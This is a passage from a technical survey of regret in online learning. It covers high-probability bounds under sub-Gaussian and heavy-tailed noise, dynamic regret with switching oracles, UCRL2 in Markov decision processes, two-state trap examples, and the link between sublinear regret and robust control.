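The first sum grows like ln T. The second is a martingale, and the usual approach is to apply Azuma–Hoeffding with steps as large as GD, where G is the largest possible length of a true gradient. This gives a bound of GD·√(2T ln(1/δ)). Zhang and colleagues instead use an exponential supermartingale, since each term is sub-Gaussian given the past, with scale at most σD. Their bound is σD·√(2T ln(1/δ)), which depends on the noise and not on the gradient bound. One of their simulations has five dimensions, α = 1, D = 2, G = 3 and σ = 0.15. With these values, a million rounds and δ = 0.025 for this sum, the bound falls from 16,300 to 815. The first sum adds at most about 190.

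We can remove the factor √T altogether by doubling the step length. Strong convexity then leaves an unused term of −(α/4)·Σ‖x_t − x⋆‖² in the regret bound. Setting λ = α/(2σ²) in the same supermartingale shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ ⟨ξ_t, x⋆ − x_t⟩ ≤ (α/4)·Σ‖x_t − x⋆‖² + (2σ²/α)·ln(1/δ),

and the two sums over ‖x_t − x⋆‖² cancel. In the example the noise now adds about 0.2, and the first sum doubles to about 390. High-probability regret is then logarithmic in T, which fits the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, where the 95th percentile of regret grew logarithmically.

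Their second result concerns a learner that sees only a noisy value of the loss f_t(x_t) and no gradient. For some constant c, every such learner has regret of at least c·ln(1/δ) with probability at least δ on some problem. The two theorems do not establish the genuine separation that Zhang and colleagues claim between this linear growth in ln(1/δ) and the √(ln(1/δ)) in their bound for learners that see gradients. The lower bound holds only for δ between about T^(−0.068) and 1/4, a range that is empty until roughly 700 million rounds and includes δ = 0.05 only after about 10^19. Within that range c·ln(1/δ) is at most of order ln T, far below the gradient learner's bound, which has a factor of √T. The proof also shows that regret exceeds c·ln(1/δ) in most runs, so the theorem describes typical regret rather than regret in rare bad runs. Their simulation is better evidence of a separation.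 In 20,000 runs of 2,000 rounds, the upper quantiles of regret grew about linearly in ln(1/δ) for one algorithm that sees only loss values, and more slowly with gradients.

### Rewards that change

The strongest oracle takes the best action in every round, and regret against it is called dynamic regret. Without a limit on how much the rewards change, no learner can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret. Suppose that before each round a fair coin decides which of two actions has reward 1 and which has reward 0. Past rounds give no information about the next toss, so every learner's expected reward is 1/2 per round, while the oracle's is 1. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, expected dynamic regret is 500,000. The best single action in hindsight has an expected total reward only about 0.4·√T above T/2, so expected regret against it is about 400.

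Comparing the learner with the best single action can also set too low a standard. Suppose each of ten actions pays 1 during its own tenth of the run and 0 otherwise. The best single action earns 0.1 per round, but an oracle that may switch actions nine times earns 1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi say that regret against the best single action can be vacuous in such cases, and they recommend a switching oracle.

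Neu adapts Exp3-IX to an oracle that may switch at most J times. After each round the algorithm redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among all actions, so no action's weight becomes too small to recover. If the user names δ in advance, regret is at most about

2√(2KTJ·ln(KT/(δJ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is sublinear if J·ln(T/J) grows more slowly than T. In the example with ten actions, the bound after a million rounds is about 110,000, so the learner earns nearly 0.9 per round.

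When the learner picks points in a convex set, the oracle may drift gradually instead of jumping. Its path length P is the total distance it moves, and Λ = 1 + P/D lies between 1, for a fixed point, and T. Aggarwal (2026), in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, published in July, determines the best possible expected regret when the learner sees gradients with heavy-tailed noise. The noise in each round satisfies E[‖ξ_t‖^(1+ε)] ≤ σ^(1+ε) for some ε between 0 and 1. Up to constants, the best average regret is

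GD·(Λ/T)^(1/2) + σD·(Λ/T)^(ε/(1+ε)),

or GD if that is smaller. Average regret therefore vanishes exactly when the oracle's movement grows more slowly than T. With Λ/T = 0.0001, the noise term is 0.01·σD for finite variance (ε = 1), 0.046·σD for ε = 1/2 and 0.43·σD for ε = 0.1.

Aggarwal's algorithm reaches this rate, for each fixed ε, without knowing G, σ, ε or P. It runs several copies of AdaGrad, a form of gradient descent that sets its step length from the gradients seen so far. One copy restarts every round, another every 2 rounds, another every 4, and so on, and the algorithm combines them with exponential weights. For a copy that restarts every L rounds, the noise term in the regret is of order σD·L^(1/(1+ε))·(T/L + Λ), where T/L is the number of restarts and Λ measures the oracle's movement between them. The two parts balance at L = T/Λ, whatever ε is. In a simulation of 65,536 rounds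 with infinite-variance noise and a target that jumped 1,024 times, plain AdaGrad had a mean regret of about 32,300 and the combined learner about 10,300. When the target never moved, both had about 650.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a similar bound holds with the noise term multiplied by a constant times δ^(−1/(1+ε)). For ε = 1/2, this power of δ is 7.4 at δ = 0.05 and 100 at δ = 0.001. The bounds for the robust averages in the previous section depended on δ only through ln(1/δ), but Aggarwal's assumption is weaker. It limits the noise only on average over all runs, so the noise can be concentrated in a few of them. In Aggarwal's counterexample, the gradients are exact in most runs. In a fraction 10δ of runs, most observations are zero and a few are very large, so the learner often goes through long stretches without information. Under this assumption, no learner can improve the joint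 dependence on Λ and δ in the noise term. Aggarwal cites a method by Yang and colleagues (2025) that clips large gradients and has a bound that depends on δ only through ln(1/δ), but it assumes that the moments are bounded given the past and has to know ε.

### Environments with states

In a Markov decision process, actions also affect later states and rewards. In each round the learner sees the current state, picks one of K actions, receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state, whose distribution depends only on the old state and the action. The oracle knows all these distributions and earns the highest possible long-run average reward, ρ⋆. Regret is T·ρ⋆ minus the rewards received, so it includes the noise in those rewards.

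The best-known learner for this problem is UCRL2, by Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer. It applies UCB's optimism to whole environments. From its data it builds a set of plausible environments, finds the most rewarding one and follows the best policy for it until it has collected enough new data. According to *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013), with probability at least 1 − δ its average reward over T rounds falls short of ρ⋆ by at most

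34·H·S·√(K·ln(T/δ)/T).

Here S is the number of states and H is the diameter, the expected time to travel between the two states that are farthest apart by the fastest strategy. The learner does not need to know H. The bound depends on H because a learner that ends up in a bad state needs time to get back.

The bound is sublinear in T but weak for ordinary values of T. With two states, two actions, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound divided by T drops below 1, the largest possible average shortfall, only after about 18 million rounds, and reaches 0.1 after about 2.3 billion. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) writes out the sum that the bound with constant 34 simplifies. After a million rounds in this example, that sum is about a third as large as the simplified bound. The paper also replaces H with a measure that counts only the reward missed while moving between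 states. Later algorithms improved the rate to √(h·S·K·T), where h measures how much more a good starting state is worth than a bad one. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) gives a tractable algorithm with this rate and describes an earlier one that reached it but was not tractable.

### A trap with two states

The diameter is finite only if the learner can get from any state to any other under some policy, as *Logarithmic regret bounds for continuous-time average-reward Markov decision processes* (2022) notes. Otherwise, regret may be linear for every learner.

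Suppose the learner starts in a state called home. The action "stay" pays 1/2 and keeps the learner there. The action "go" pays 0 and moves the learner to a second state, which it can never leave. The second state pays 1 in every round in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. The oracle chooses "go" in environment 1, earning an average of 1, and "stay" in environment 2, earning an average of 1/2.

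The learner sees the same rewards in both environments until it goes, so the round in which it goes cannot depend on which environment it is in. If it goes in round t, its regret over T rounds is (t + 1)/2 in environment 1, where it waited too long, and (T − t + 1)/2 in environment 2, where it should have stayed. The two regrets add up to T/2 + 1, or to T/2 if the learner never goes. So any learner, even a randomized one, has expected regret of at least T/4 in at least one of the two environments.

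If the learner instead left the second state after ten rounds on average, it would lose only about 5 in reward from one visit in environment 2, so it could visit the state to find out which environment it is in. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) studies an example with two states, where one action leads to the rewarding state with a small probability q. When q > 0, the diameter is 1/q and the best average reward is 1, but when q = 0, the diameter is infinite and the best average reward is 1/2. A learner that has tried the action 1,000 times without success cannot tell q = 0 from q = 0.0001, because even at q = 0.0001 all 1,000 tries fail in about 90% of runs.

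### Learning as protection against the worst case

Wang and Si connect regret to robust control, where the goal is a policy whose long-run average reward is as high as possible in the worst of a set of possible environments. One of these environments is the real one, and it never changes. Most methods assume that the uncertainty about each state is separate. This assumption fails when, for example, one unknown genetic factor affects how a patient moves between several states of health.

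Wang and Si prove that a policy is optimal for this problem if its expected regret is sublinear in every environment on the list. Let ρ⋆(e) be the best possible average reward in environment e. A learner with sublinear regret averages ρ⋆(e) in the long run in each e, so its worst case is the smallest ρ⋆(e) on the list. No policy can average more than ρ⋆(e) in any e, so none has a better worst case. For example, if the list contains two environments with best averages of 0.8 and 0.6, the learner achieves both, and no policy can guarantee more than 0.6. The proof holds however the uncertainties are linked.

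Sublinear regret is sufficient for robust optimality but not necessary. In the two-state trap, a policy that always stays gets an average reward of 1/2 in both environments. This is the best possible worst case, although the policy's regret in environment 1 is linear. Wang and Si give a harsher trap with three states, where one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The two environments differ only in which action leads to which reward. The best average reward is 1 in both, but no policy can guarantee more than 1/2. To exclude such cases, they assume weak communication, meaning that the learner can travel between all states except some that it eventually leaves for good under any policy. Under this assumption, existing learners have high-probability regret bounds of order √T, up to logarithms, which the restarting method described earlier converts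 into sublinear expected regret.

### Optimal averages and poor early performance

A long-run average does not depend on any finite period, so a policy that earns nothing for a billion rounds and plays perfectly afterwards is optimal by this criterion. Wang and Si define the transient value to measure what such policies lose. It is the expected total reward over T rounds minus T times the best worst-case average, in the limit as T grows and in the least favourable environment.

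They show that the transient value has an upper limit but no lower one. For any rate of growth slower than T, there is a policy with an optimal long-run average whose total shortfall outgrows that rate. Their example has one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 0. By round T_n, the policy has played the bad action in a fraction 1/n of the rounds. With T_n = 10^n, it has lost a sixth of the possible reward after a million rounds and a twelfth after a trillion. Its average reward still tends to 1, but its shortfall is about 167 times √T at a million rounds and 83,000 times √T at a trillion.

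Ordinary learners do better than this, but their transient value falls without limit because they never stop exploring. Wang and Si avoid this with a policy that does not explore at first. In each epoch it plays the best policy for the worst environment on the list and tests whether the observed moves between states fit that environment. If the test rejects, the policy switches to an ordinary learner for the rest of the epoch. The test compares likelihoods averaged over many alternative environments, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to a chosen ρ, much as in the mixture bound for sub-Gaussian noise. Detecting a real mismatch takes on the order of ln(1/ρ) rounds on average.

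The resulting policy has an optimal worst-case average, and its shortfall always stays below a constant. This does not contradict the lower bounds on regret, because the shortfall is measured against the best average in the worst environment. If the real environment is better than that, the policy can lose reward while it learns and still be ahead of the target. If the best averages in two environments are 0.8 and 0.6, a learner that averages 0.7 over some period in the first is 0.1 per round above the robust target and 0.1 per round below the oracle that knows the environment.
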